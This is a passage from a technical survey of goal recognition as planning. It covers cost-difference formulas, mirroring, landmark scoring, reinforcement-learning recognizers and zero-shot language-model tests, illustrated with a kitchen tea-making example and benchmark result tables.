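Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose the woman likes a warm cup, so she pours in some hot water, boils the kettle again and then makes her tea. The flatmate hears two pours. His model has no fact for a warm cup, so the lowest-cost plan for tea that fits what he heard costs 6 instead of 4. Coffee fails for the same reason, and the bottle fits even less well. The optimal goal set is therefore empty, although she acted sensibly given what she wanted. A library would also fail unless its designer had thought of warming the cup, but that designer could fix it by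 adding a single method. The designer of the domain model has to add the missing fact, the actions that affect it and the goal of having tea in a warm cup.

Someone also has to produce the model, which Meneguzzi and Pereira call one of the key bottlenecks in goal recognition, since few techniques can learn models in the form that most recognizers use. The 2009 method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the actor and the observer know the full initial state. A flatmate who didn't know the kettle was already full, for example, would be planning from the wrong initial state.

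A domain model also omits habits. The library recorded that she uses the kettle nine times in ten, but the model treats the kettle and the pan as equally good. The designer can express her preference only by giving the pan a higher action cost. That would in effect rule out the pan, because the test rejects a goal if the observed actions raise the cost of achieving it even slightly. If she then used the pan, the flatmate would conclude that she wasn't making tea, coffee or a hot-water bottle.

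The most serious weakness is this all-or-nothing treatment of cost. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledged it in 2010 with the example of an actor who wanders slightly while crossing a grid. The path isn't part of a shortest route to any of the six possible destinations, so the 2009 test rejects them all, including the one the actor eventually reaches. With very few observations, every candidate may pass. They had already suggested, at the end of the 2009 paper, using the size of the cost increase to measure how improbable a goal is, and they based their probabilistic version on this idea the next year.

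### Using a library of plans to guide a planner

Ramírez and Geffner used planning to do recognition. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, using ideas from recognition to improve a planner's search. During search, a planner has many unfinished sequences of actions and must choose which to extend. Rosa and colleagues treat each sequence as the behaviour of an actor and ask how strongly it suggests that the actor is heading for the goal.

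Their theoretical model uses a plan library containing a weighted sample of complete action sequences. Each sequence either reaches the goal or can't continue without returning to an earlier state. For an unfinished sequence O and the goal G, the likelihood P(O | G) is the share of the successful sequences, by weight, that begin with O. The posterior P(G | O) is the share of all sequences beginning with O that succeed.

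These two measures can favour different choices. Suppose the library has ten sequences of equal weight, four of which reach the goal. Five begin with action a, and three of those succeed. One begins with b and succeeds, and the other four begin with c and fail.

| First action | P(O \| G) | P(G \| O) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| b | 1/4 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

A planner that follows the posterior chooses b and goes directly to the goal, while one that follows the likelihood starts with a, where more of the solutions lie. Rosa and colleagues proved that following the likelihood leads to the lowest-cost plan in the library if lower-cost plans have greater weight, though it may take more search.

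No planner has such a library for a new problem, since that would mean already having the solutions. Rosa and colleagues instead generate 100 relaxed plans at the start and use them to estimate how often each fact becomes true on the way to the goal. The planner then gives priority to sequences that produce the facts most typical of those plans. They used this preference to break ties in an existing planner and ran it on 1,831 benchmark problems, with a 30-minute limit on each. The original planner solved 1,510, the version that uses the likelihood solved an average of 1,560, and the version that uses the posterior solved 1,556. A stronger planner built on the likelihood version solved 1,655, and the best existing planner they tested solved 1,641.

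The plans were often longer, however. The original planner found the lower-cost plan in about 761 problems, and the likelihood version in about 370. Planners like these could help an observer who needs only good plans, as in the FF approximation, but they wouldn't speed up the exact test of 2009, which needs optimal costs.

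## Weighing goals by the extra cost of the observed actions

The 2009 test rejects a goal if the observed actions add any extra cost, so when the woman warmed her cup before making tea, the flatmate had no candidate goals left. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner replaced the test with a probability for each goal that falls gradually as the extra cost rises.

Their example of an actor who wanders slightly across a grid shows the difference. The grid is 11 by 11, a straight move costs 1, and a diagonal move costs √2. After six steps, reaching goal A by a route that includes the observed moves costs about 3.2 more than reaching it by one that doesn't. For goal C the extra cost is only about 0.8, so C is now more probable than A, though neither is ruled out. The leading goals are A, B and C at first, then C and D, and finally E alone, the actor's destination.

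### Two plans for each goal

The observer calls a planner twice for each goal G. One call finds the cheapest plan that contains the observations O in order. The other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't, which may include some of the observed actions but not the whole sequence. The cost difference is

D = c\*(G + O) − c\*(G + not O).

An unmodified planner can handle both calls because Ramírez and Geffner again turn the observations into facts that the plan must make true or leave false. D is positive when the goal costs more to reach with the observed actions than without them, and negative when it costs less.

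Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of each kind of behaviour falls exponentially with the cost of its cheapest plan. P(O | G) is then proportional to exp(−β · c\*(G + O)), and P(not O | G) to exp(−β · c\*(G + not O)). The two must add up to 1, so

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βD)).

The positive constant β sets how strongly extra cost counts against a goal. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior.

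For the warmed cup, the lowest-cost tea plan has a cost of 6 with the two pours the flatmate heard and 4 without them, so D is 2. D is also 2 for coffee, and it is 4 for the hot-water bottle. With equal priors and β at 1, tea and coffee each get a posterior of about 0.46 and the bottle gets 0.07. He is back to "tea or coffee", which is all he could infer from the sounds.

In this invented example, the differences are more widely spread and the three goals have equal priors. The table shows the results for two values of β.

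| Goal | D | Likelihood, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 1 | Likelihood, β = 0.1 | Posterior, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 0.881 | 0.63 | 0.550 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0 | 0.500 | 0.36 | 0.500 | 0.34 |
| Third | 4 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.28 |

With β at 0.1, the third goal remains a serious possibility, and as β approaches zero, the posteriors approach the priors. Increasing β can make the first goal at most twice as probable as the second, because the first goal's likelihood can't exceed 1 and the second's stays at 0.5.

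The negative value comes from comparing O with "not O" instead of with the optimal cost alone. Suppose an actor who can't move diagonally starts by going up. One possible goal is directly above her, and two others are above her but off to the side. The move lies on a shortest route to all three, but only the goal directly above has no equally short route that starts another way. Ramírez and Geffner want that goal to score highest because it makes the observation most likely. If every plan for a goal includes the observations, D is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1. That would be true of tea and coffee in a kitchen with no pan, where making either drink would be certain to produce the sounds the flatmate heard.

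The formula only partly follows this idea, because it uses the lowest-cost plan of each kind and ignores how many there are. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and one fits the observations, the likelihood should be 0.25, but D is zero and the formula gives 0.5. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and consider the approximation reasonable when the best plan of each kind costs much less than the rest. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows how arbitrary the results can be, using a grid where one goal has a single shortest path, another has two, and a third has 3,003. The observed move lies on a shortest path to each. The formula gives the first goal the highest likelihood and the other two the same likelihood, although the move is far more likely under the goal with two paths than under the one with 3,003.

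### How often the true goal came out on top

Ramírez and Geffner tested the formula in six domains with equal priors. They derived three by hand from other researchers' plan libraries, including Geib and Goldman's library of computer intrusions. For each problem they hid a goal and a plan, then gave the recognizer a sample of the plan's actions. The table gives averages over 15 problems per domain when the recognizer received 30% of the actions. The fast planner stops at the first plan it finds.

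| Domain | Candidate goals | Optimal planner, time | True goal on top | Goals tied on top | Fast planner, time | True goal on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling with blocks | 20 | 1,269 s | 100% | 3.25 | 53 s | 50% |
| Navigation with keys | 7.5 | 155 s | 100% | 1.00 | 5.4 s | 100% |
| Computer intrusion | 15 | 73 s | 100% | 1.13 | 4.1 s | 100% |
| Package delivery | 10 | 1,072 s | 100% | 1.07 | 4.6 s | 87% |
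| Student on a campus | 2 | 0.9 s | 100% | 1.00 | 0.7 s | 80% |
| Preparing a meal | 3 | 145 s | 93% | 1.21 | 0.7 s | 93% |

The fast planner saves a lot of time but does badly on the spelling problems. D is the difference between two plan costs, so an unnecessarily long plan for either one can change its sign. In a third setting, the planner could keep improving its plans for up to four minutes per problem, and at this level of observation it ranked the true goal first as often as the optimal planner did.

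The new formula was meant to handle inefficient actors, but these scores provide little evidence of how well it does so. The hidden plans were optimal in the first four domains. Only the campus and meal problems used suboptimal plans, and they had just two and three candidate goals, respectively.

Even with exact costs, the observed actions can justify ranking a false goal above the true one. If the actor's goal only permits those actions and another goal requires them, the other goal will rank higher until she does something that distinguishes the two.

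### Scoring many plans, with penalties for bad observations

The cost difference treats every observation as real. If the flatmate imagines a sound that no plan for tea can explain, tea gets a probability of zero. The formula also ignores what he should have heard and didn't. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, address both problems by giving each candidate plan π a score:

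V(π) = cost(π) + b₁ · M + b₂ · N.

M is the number of facts that the plan would have made true and that the observer could have seen but didn't. N is the number of observations that the plan doesn't explain. The observations here are facts, such as a full cup, because a sensor often detects the effect of an action rather than the action itself.

In their experiments, Sohrabi and colleagues set b₁ to 2 and b₂ to 4. If the flatmate could have heard only the two sounds he did hear, he could reconcile them with the goal of a hot-water bottle in two ways. He could suppose that she poured a cup and boiled the kettle again, which adds 2 to the plan's cost, or that he imagined the pouring, which adds 4. The planner would choose the first explanation. If the extra actions had cost more than 4, it would have discarded the sound of pouring.

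A single run of the planner produces a whole set of plans for all the goals together, instead of two plans for each goal. The weight of each plan is

1 − β′ · V(π) / ΣV,

where ΣV is the sum of the scores in the set and β′ is a constant. The weights, once scaled to add up to 1, give probabilities for plans, and adding up those of the plans that reach a goal gives the goal's probability. Four plans with equal scores get 0.25 each. With large sets, though, the scores hardly matter unless the designer raises β′. Among 1,000 plans, an average one has a weight of 0.999 with β′ at 1, and one with twice the average score has 0.998. The probability of a goal is then little more than its share of the plans in the set, so the way the planner chooses that set becomes very important.

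Sohrabi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the set of plans. One planner looked for the 1,000 best (lowest-scoring) plans, and the other for 50 substantially different plans. They compared these with the 2010 method on over 1,000 problems in four domains, and in half of the test conditions they added two false observations to each sequence. Their main measure counts a success if the true goal is the most likely or has a probability above 0.05. By that measure, the diverse plans succeeded in 83% of cases, the 1,000 best plans in 60% and the 2010 method in 59%. With false observations, the figures were 79%, 46% and 35%.

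A threshold of 0.05 is generous, especially with only two or three goals. Averaging the published results for the most likely goal alone gives a different picture:

| Method | True goal on top, no false observations | True goal on top, two false observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost difference (2010) | 75% | 32% |
| 1,000 best plans | 72% | 39% |
| 50 diverse plans | 56% | 49% |

The 2010 method is therefore slightly better when every observation is true, but its accuracy drops sharply when some are false. In the navigation domain, it ranked the true goal first in at least 81% of problems without false observations and in at most 5% of problems with them. The method that uses the 1,000 best plans would probably have done better with more time, since its planner often failed to finish the intrusion problems within 30 minutes.

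Because the method keeps whole plans, it can also recognize how the actor is pursuing a goal. Sohrabi and colleagues tested this on random parts of the true plan, since many of the domains' actions can come in any order. Using the 1,000 best plans, the method gave the right part a high probability in 43% of cases, compared with 25% using the diverse plans.

### Mirroring

An observer watching a robot cross a room gets a new position every moment, and each time the 2010 method would call the planner twice per goal. The second call finds the lowest-cost path that doesn't comply with the observations. In continuous space it adds almost nothing, because that path costs practically the same as the optimal one. If the robot has wasted effort, the optimal path itself doesn't comply. If it hasn't, a path that narrowly misses one observed point doesn't comply either, and the detour adds almost no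 cost. Dividing the room into squares would rule out such near misses, but *Mirroring* (Vered, 2018) shows that every fixed division discards information, which makes recognition worse in some cases.

Mirroring, which Vered developed with Gal Kaminka, drops the second call. The name refers to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey handles an object and when it sees another animal do so. The observer likewise uses its own planner to work out what it would do in the actor's place:

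1. Before the actor moves, it plans an ideal route from the start to each goal.
2. When an observation arrives, it adds it to the path so far and plans only the remainder, from the latest position to each goal.
3. It compares the cost of the ideal route with the cost of the observed path plus the remainder.

The score for each goal is the ratio

c\*(G) / c\*(G + O),

and dividing each score by the total gives the probabilities. A ratio of 1 means that the actor has wasted nothing. Masters and Sardina note that this ratio matches human judgments about goals well. It also has no β to set, and it treats waste as relative. Two extra steps reduce the score of a four-step plan to 0.67 but that of a hundred-step plan only to 0.98, whereas the cost difference penalizes both equally. The penalties are mild, however. After the first two sounds in the kitchen, with equal priors, the ratio gives the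 hot-water bottle a probability of 0.23, while the cost difference with β at 1 gives it 0.11. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* puts the same ratio inside an exponential, which lets the designer make the penalties sharper.

Reusing the observed path reduces the number of planner calls. With |G| goals and |O| observations, Meneguzzi and Pereira put the maximum at |G| · (|O| + 1) calls, against 2 · |G| · |O| for the 2010 method. For five goals and 20 observations, that is 105 calls instead of 200. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, added two shortcuts that improved both speed and accuracy. The first skips replanning when a new observation doesn't require it, so in the best case the observer in this example needs only the five original plans. The second drops a goal when the actor turns away from it by more than a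 set angle, which could rule out the correct goal if the only road to it bends away first.

Vered tested mirroring on over a thousand problems in three continuous and six classical planning domains. The method still depends on a good account of the path so far. In navigation, the observer can fill a gap by joining two positions, but in a kitchen it may not know what state the missing actions produced.

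### When the latest position is enough

Masters and Sardina looked for a cheaper version of the 2010 formula for actors moving around a map. They first replaced the cost of not complying with the optimal cost:

D₁ = c(s, O, g) − c(s, g).

Here s is the start, g is a goal, and c(s, O, g) is the cost of the cheapest path through the observed positions. They proved that D₁ equals D unless every optimal path to the goal passes through the observations. If the actor has wasted any effort, no optimal path includes everything she did, so an optimal path is the cheapest one that doesn't comply with the observations. If she has wasted none but another optimal path avoids one of the observed positions, that path has the same cost. The proof also holds for general planning problems, such as making tea.

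The exceptional case, in which D is negative and D₁ is zero, arises on railway lines. Suppose a passenger boards a London Underground train at Edgware Road and an observer sees her at Great Portland Street, which is on the way to King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street. The simpler formula ranks the three stations equally, but the original ranks King's Cross first because reaching it the other way round the Circle Line would be the biggest detour. Masters and Sardina doubt that this is a good reason to think she is going there.

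Their second simplification removes the path altogether. The cheapest path through the observations consists of a part up to the latest position n, which is the same for every goal, and a part from n to the goal. When the observer compares two goals, the first part cancels out, leaving

D₂ = c(n, g) − c(s, g).

This gives the same ranking as D₁, so an observer monitoring an airport needs to know only where a traveller came in and where she is now. Her detours to buy coffee or a newspaper don't affect the ranking. If the entrances and gates are known, the observer can compute the ranking for every position in advance.

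Subtracting the same amount from every D still changes the probabilities, because it moves the goals to a different part of the likelihood curve. The ranking is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only when the priors are equal. When they are unequal, a goal that ranks second under D₁ can rank first under D₂, because D₂ gives flatter likelihoods.

Masters and Sardina ran the formulas on 774 problems using maps from a video game and layouts of connected rooms. D₁ always gave the same probabilities as the original, and all versions ranked the same goal first. With D₂, the probability of the true goal differed from the original's by an average of up to 0.49 in some conditions. Adding a large constant to D₂ reduced this difference to about 0.05 at most. In the room layouts, when the observer saw the first 20% of an optimal path, the original formula took an average of 94.5 seconds, D₁ took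 7.2 and D₂ took 3.4. With more observations, the original often exceeded a three-minute limit.

The same reasoning tells a guard how close to a gate a traveller must come before that gate is the most probable destination. Let a be the distance from the entrance to the gate, b the distance from the entrance to another gate, and c the distance between the two gates. The radius is

r = (c + a − b) / 2,

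or the smallest such value if there are several other gates. For distances of a = 11, b = 8 and c = 9, it is 6. All distances are path costs, so a traveller on the far side of a wall may be outside the radius even if the gate is a few metres away.

Ignoring the path works on a map because a position includes every fact that affects the remaining cost. The flatmate who hears water going into a cup would also need to know whether there was a tea bag in the cup. He can't use D₂ unless each observation reveals every fact that affects the remaining cost.

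### Objections to relying on cost

Each of these formulas uses the observer's own estimate of what actions cost the actor, and that estimate may be wrong. The usual response is to lower β, which Masters and Sardina describe as adjusting the assumption that actor and observer share a cost function. Lowering β makes the observer more cautious about everything, including the costs it has estimated correctly.

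The observer can do better if it knows about a particular preference. The woman uses the kettle nine times in ten, which the 2009 test had no good way to record. With β at 1, the flatmate can record it by making heating water in the pan cost 2.2 more than in the kettle. Hearing her fill the pan then has a likelihood of 0.1 for all three goals, as in the plan library, so his probabilities don't change. But if she uses the pan only for coffee and he doesn't know this, he learns nothing from a sound that would reveal her goal to anyone who knew her habits.

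Priors can also cause errors if the observer updates them wrongly. The likelihood covers the whole observation sequence, so each new calculation has to start from the original prior. An observer that starts from its latest posterior counts the earlier observations again. In the invented example, counting the same evidence twice raises the first goal's probability from 0.63 to 0.76. The updating procedure therefore matters, and Masters and Vered complained that papers often leave it unclear.

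Deception is a harder problem, since a false clue can take very little effort. Suppose the woman is making coffee but rattles the tea tin, and the flatmate mistakes the sound for a tea bag going into the cup. Every plan for tea includes putting a tea bag in the cup, so tea has a likelihood of 1. That action would be one wasted step for coffee or the hot-water bottle, so each has a likelihood of 0.27. From equal priors, tea rises to 0.65 and coffee falls to 0.17.

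D₂ can be fooled in a different way, because it can't distinguish an actor who zigzags between all the gates and stops beside one from an actor who walked straight there. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) addresses this with a measure of how suboptimal the actor's behaviour is and a formula that lowers the observer's confidence as the behaviour looks less rational. This makes the observer less likely to be confidently wrong about the zigzagging traveller, but it doesn't reveal the actor's real goal. It also helps less with the tea tin, where the deception adds only one step.

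Planning time remains a problem for tasks more complicated than navigation. The spelling problems needed 40 optimal plans each and took the 2010 method over 20 minutes, and an observer following the actor live would have to repeat much of that after every move. D₁ halves the number of new plans because the observer can compute each goal's optimal cost once and reuse it, but the observer still has to find a new plan through the observations for every goal.

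## Landmarks, learned policies and language models as substitutes for repeated planning

A planner-based observer spends most of its time finding complete plans, although it only needs enough information to compare the goals. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) replaces these plans with a list of landmarks, which are things the actor can't avoid on the way to a goal.

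A *landmark* for a goal is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for that goal, or an action that every such plan must contain. In the kitchen, hot water is a landmark for tea. A full kettle isn't one, because the woman could use the pan instead. The tea bag in the cup and the full cup are also landmarks, because together they make up the goal.

Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so Pereira and colleagues use a fast algorithm from 2004 that finds only some of them. The algorithm works backwards from the goal. The only action that fills the cup needs hot water, so hot water is a candidate. The algorithm then removes every action that heats water and checks whether she could still fill the cup, ignoring deletions as in a relaxed plan. She couldn't, so hot water is a landmark. The recognizer does this once for each goal and never runs a planner.

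When an observation arrives, the recognizer marks as achieved any landmarks among the action's preconditions and effects. It also marks landmarks that were true at the start and those that must have come earlier, which partly makes up for missing observations.

### Scoring RED, BED and SAD

In Pereira and colleagues' example, a robot hand is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. At the start, D is on B, E is on A, and R and S are on the table. The observer sees the hand lift E off A and put it on D. The algorithm finds ten landmarks for RED, some of which combine several facts:

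| Part of the goal | Landmarks achieved | Landmarks not yet achieved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R is clear | R clear | none | 1/1 |
| R is on E | R clear on the table, hand empty | holding R with E clear; R on E | 1/3 |
| E is on D | E clear on A, hand empty; holding E with D clear; E on D | none | 3/3 |
| D is on the table | D clear on B, hand empty | holding D; D on the table | 1/3 |

The *goal completion* score is the average of the shares, (1 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/3) / 4, or about 0.67. The hand has already moved D to the table, but the observer missed it. Putting E on D requires only that D be clear, so the recognizer can't count the move.

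Many of these landmarks give little evidence of which word the hand is spelling. For example, all three words need D on the table. The *uniqueness* score therefore gives each landmark a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of candidate goals that share it, and divides the weight of the achieved landmarks by the total weight. For RED this is 3.67 / 6.33, or 0.58.

| Word | Goal completion | Uniqueness |
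|---|---|---|
| RED | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| SAD | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| BED | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The recognizer returns the highest-scoring goal and any others that score within a chosen threshold of it. With a threshold of 0.1, goal completion returns RED and SAD, while uniqueness returns only RED.

Pereira and colleagues proved that the true goal always ranks first, possibly in a tie, if the observer sees the whole plan and no candidate goal is part of another. The second condition matters on a map, where one destination may lie on the only road to another. The nearer destination then scores at least as high as the farther one throughout the journey, even after the actor has driven past it.

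That happens because the scores never fall, so wasted effort doesn't count against a goal as it does in the cost difference. Suppose the flatmate hears the kettle filling and water going into a cup. Goal completion gives tea, coffee and the hot-water bottle 0.5 each, because it counts hot water as progress towards filling the bottle even though the water has just gone into a cup. The uniqueness score does better, giving each drink 0.45 and the bottle 0.25.

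### Accuracy and speed against planners

Pereira and colleagues tested the scores in 15 domains, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem, and compared them with other methods, including Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 relaxed-plan method and 2010 cost-difference method. The table below shows the results for four domains when the recognizer saw 30% of the actions. Each cell gives how often the returned set contained the true goal, the average size of that set, and the time.

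| Domain (candidate goals) | Goal completion, threshold 0.1 | Relaxed plans (2009) | Cost difference (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling with blocks (20) | 79%, 4.0 goals, 0.16 s | 87%, 3.6 goals, 1.7 s | 75%, 7.8 goals, 1,281 s |
| Package delivery (10.5) | 95%, 2.1 goals, 0.64 s | 99%, 1.4 goals, 1.8 s | 82%, 2.3 goals, 412 s |
| Dockside robots (7.25) | 95%, 3.6 goals, 0.55 s | 81%, 3.3 goals, 3.0 s | 30%, 1.6 goals, 1,476 s |
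| Pushing boxes, or Sokoban (7.25) | 77%, 1.8 goals, 0.56 s | 89%, 4.1 goals, 4.4 s | 51%, 1.2 goals, 850 s |

Landmarks are clearly faster, taking at most about 0.7 seconds in any domain. They are also more accurate than the cost-difference method, but that method repeatedly hit the time limit, which probably explains many of its failures. Relaxed plans did better than landmarks by both measures in the first two domains, but did badly with the dockside robots, whose plans average 52 actions. In that domain, the accuracy of relaxed plans fell from 83% to 68% as the recognizer observed more of the plan, while the accuracy of landmark scores rose to 100%.

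Landmarks help least when the observer has seen few actions, because it may not have seen any landmarks yet. With 10% of the actions observed and no threshold, goal completion found the true word in only 40% of the spelling problems.

Goal completion's accuracy with false observations varied by domain. In navigation with keys, two false observations per problem reduced the cost-difference method's accuracy to 10% or less, while goal completion was 59% to 100% accurate. In the kitchen domain, goal completion was only 11% to 60% accurate, and the uniqueness score was much more accurate.

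A recognizer can also use landmarks to discard unlikely goals before calling a planner. In a domain of drivers and trucks, with 70% of the actions visible, this filtering cut the cost-difference method's average time from 891 to 309 seconds and raised its accuracy from 55% to 92%. In a planetary rover domain, with 30% of the actions visible, the filtering saved little time and often discarded the true goal, so accuracy fell from 94% to 57%. Shvo and McIlraith later used landmarks to choose what an observer should sense in order to rule out goals.

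Some domains have few useful landmarks. An actor can cross an open room without passing through any particular point in between. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) describes a domain where the only landmarks are facts in the initial state and the goal. The paper's method instead compares the observed facts with the probability of observing each fact on the way to each goal.

### Learning how an actor would pursue each goal

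All of these methods need a domain model. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) removes the need to write one by using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to reward. Its program, GRAQL, receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.9. For each goal g, GRAQL learns a table of values Q_g(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s.

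Suppose the kettle is full, the water is hot and there is a tea bag in the cup, and the flatmate sees the woman pour water into the cup. If the program has learned the values perfectly, that action is worth 100 for tea, which is now finished. It is worth 90 for coffee, which still needs the coffee, and 81 for the bottle, since she has to boil the kettle again and then fill it. The simplest score adds up these values over the observed steps:

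score(g) = Q_g(s₁, a₁) + … + Q_g(sₙ, aₙ).

GRAQL can also turn the values into a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and measure how far the observed actions depart from it. The policies only need to differ enough to tell the goals apart, even if they aren't good ways of reaching them, so Amado and colleagues could stop training early.

The designer no longer has to write preconditions and effects, and the observer no longer has to plan. But the program needs an environment to train in, usually a simulator, and time to train for every goal.

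A table of values also becomes impractical when there are very many states. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) replaces the table with neural networks, which can handle images and the continuous movements of a robot arm. Its system, DRACO, learns a policy for each goal and scores the goal by the average distance between the observed actions and those the policy would take in the same states. Training took an average of 13.5 minutes, compared with over 18 hours for GRAQL. Recognition then took about 0.12 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for Ramírez and Geffner's method. By these figures, DRACO would have to solve more than 400 problems with the same goals before its faster recognition made up for the training time.

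The accuracy results favour learning less consistently than Nageris and colleagues suggest. They used the F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In a small grid with lava to avoid, the planner scored 0.87 and DRACO 0.6 when given 10% of the actions. In an open grid with two goals, DRACO scored 1.0 and the planner 0.67, because the planner rated both goals equally likely. The observed behaviour came from another reinforcement learning program, so DRACO's perfect score may partly reflect tendencies shared by the two programs.

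Both systems have to train again for a new goal. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) instead trains a network to place observation sequences close together if they lead to the same goal and far apart if they don't. It can then adapt to a new goal from a single example. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the problem to cases where the domain changes as well. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, built a shared set of tests for such systems. They note that reinforcement learning recognizers need extensive training and are sensitive to changes in the domain, and that different researchers have usually evaluated them in different ways.

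A program that practises alone learns what works, which may not be what the actor does. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who always walks to the grocery store through a park, although another route is just as short. If she sets off along the other route, she is probably going to work, but a recognizer that assumes only that she takes an efficient route can't infer this. GRAIL learns a policy for each goal from recordings of people or programs pursuing it. In a grid where the actor had such preferences, its F-scores were nearly perfect, while GRAQL's were between 0.3 and 0.5. When the actor simply behaved optimally, GRAIL was about as good as the other learned recognizers or slightly worse.

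GRAIL could therefore learn that the woman in the kitchen uses the pan only for coffee. But someone first has to record her making each drink and label the recordings, much as LEXlearn requires. Elhadad and colleagues designed the preferences in the grid themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well GRAIL would learn a real person's habits.

### Asking a language model

A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people do things, so it might recognize goals without any training for the task. Gusmão and colleagues tested this in 2026 with four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and the last two are smaller models that anyone can download. The test was *zero-shot*, meaning that the prompt included no solved examples. The prompt gave the full domain model, the initial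 state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, so the models replaced the planner, but a designer still had to specify the domain and the candidate goals. Each model had to give every goal a probability and return the most likely goal or goals.

The baseline was Pereira and colleagues' landmark recognizer. The problems came from four domains: spelling with blocks, a student on a campus, drivers and trucks, and dockside robots. The first figure in the table is how often the set of goals a recognizer returned contained the true goal. The second is precision, which falls as the recognizer returns more goals alongside the true one.

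| Share of plan seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% / 39% | 67% / 28% | 47% / 15% | 44% / 16% | 3% / 3% |
| 50% | 69% / 64% | 77% / 54% | 45% / 32% | 36% / 23% | 7% / 6% |
| 100% | 99% / 89% | 97% / 94% | 79% / 66% | 45% / 32% | 25% / 24% |

With 10% of the plan visible, GPT-OSS's large apparent lead over the landmark recognizer may partly reflect the number of goals it returned, an average of 4.9 compared with 1.3. With the whole plan visible, the two were about equally good. GPT-5.4 improved more slowly as more of the plan became visible, and in one blocks problem it got the final stack wrong even though it had seen every move.

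Gusmão and colleagues are a little too harsh in concluding that GPT-4o fails to use additional evidence. Its accuracy was almost the same with 10% of the plan observed as with 100%, but it returned about four goals at 10% and fewer than two at 100%, so its precision doubled. Still, 32% is very poor for an observer that has seen the entire plan.

The differences between models may have more to do with how much text they generated per problem than with their knowledge. GPT-OSS generated between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while GPT-4o generated about 900 and GPT-5.4 about 1,200. But length wasn't enough by itself, since Qwen generated the most and often returned an empty answer.

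The prompt also left out that actions might be missing from the observation sequence. When the gaps made a sequence look impossible, GPT-OSS sometimes gave every goal the same score, and Qwen sometimes refused to answer. The results for partial plans therefore depend partly on whether a model inferred that there were gaps. The landmark recognizer has rules for handling them. It took about 3 seconds per problem, compared with about 10 for GPT-4o and around 100 or more for GPT-OSS on local hardware.

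### When one planner writes the test

These problems came from a widely used collection whose plans were generated by heuristic-search planners. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such collections are biased. A planner tends to produce particular plans, while real actors may reach the same goal in other ways, so a recognizer suited to the planner's output can look better than it is.

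A test intended to be fairer used a *top-k planner*, which finds the k lowest-cost plans instead of just one. For each problem in Ramírez and Geffner's dataset, the planner generated five plans for the same goal, and actions were then randomly removed from each plan. In one example, the goal was a tower spelling "draw", and half of the actions were missing. The landmark recognizer identified the goal from only one of the five plans.

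Abdelwahed and colleagues then measured how reliably the recognizer solved all five versions of a problem. They call the share of versions it solves the *Version Coverage Score* and count the problem as solved only if that share reaches a chosen threshold. The table shows the landmark recognizer's average precision under three thresholds.

| Share of plan seen | At least one of five | At least three of five | All five |
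|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The recognizer is much less dependable on partial plans than a single test per goal would suggest, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from planner bias. Solving all five versions is harder than solving one, whichever planner produced them. Each version also lacks different actions, so the recognizer may fail because of the missing actions rather than the plan the actor chose.

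The comparison with the old dataset is also ambiguous. Abdelwahed and colleagues report 85% accuracy on the old dataset when the recognizer saw 10% of the actions, using a measure that also gives credit for rejecting wrong goals. On the new dataset, accuracy by the same measure ranges from 95% with no threshold to 76% when the recognizer must solve all five versions.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested only the landmark recognizer, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the old datasets favored it over planners or learned policies. The new plans are also among the most efficient for their goals, which leaves out actors who are inefficient or have unusual habits. They suggest using planners that deliberately look for very different plans.

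## Hierarchical task networks combined with planners

A full hierarchical task network describes both what actions do, which the tea grammar leaves out, and which combinations of actions people use, which the domain model leaves out. A plan therefore counts only if the methods can generate it and the actor can carry it out.

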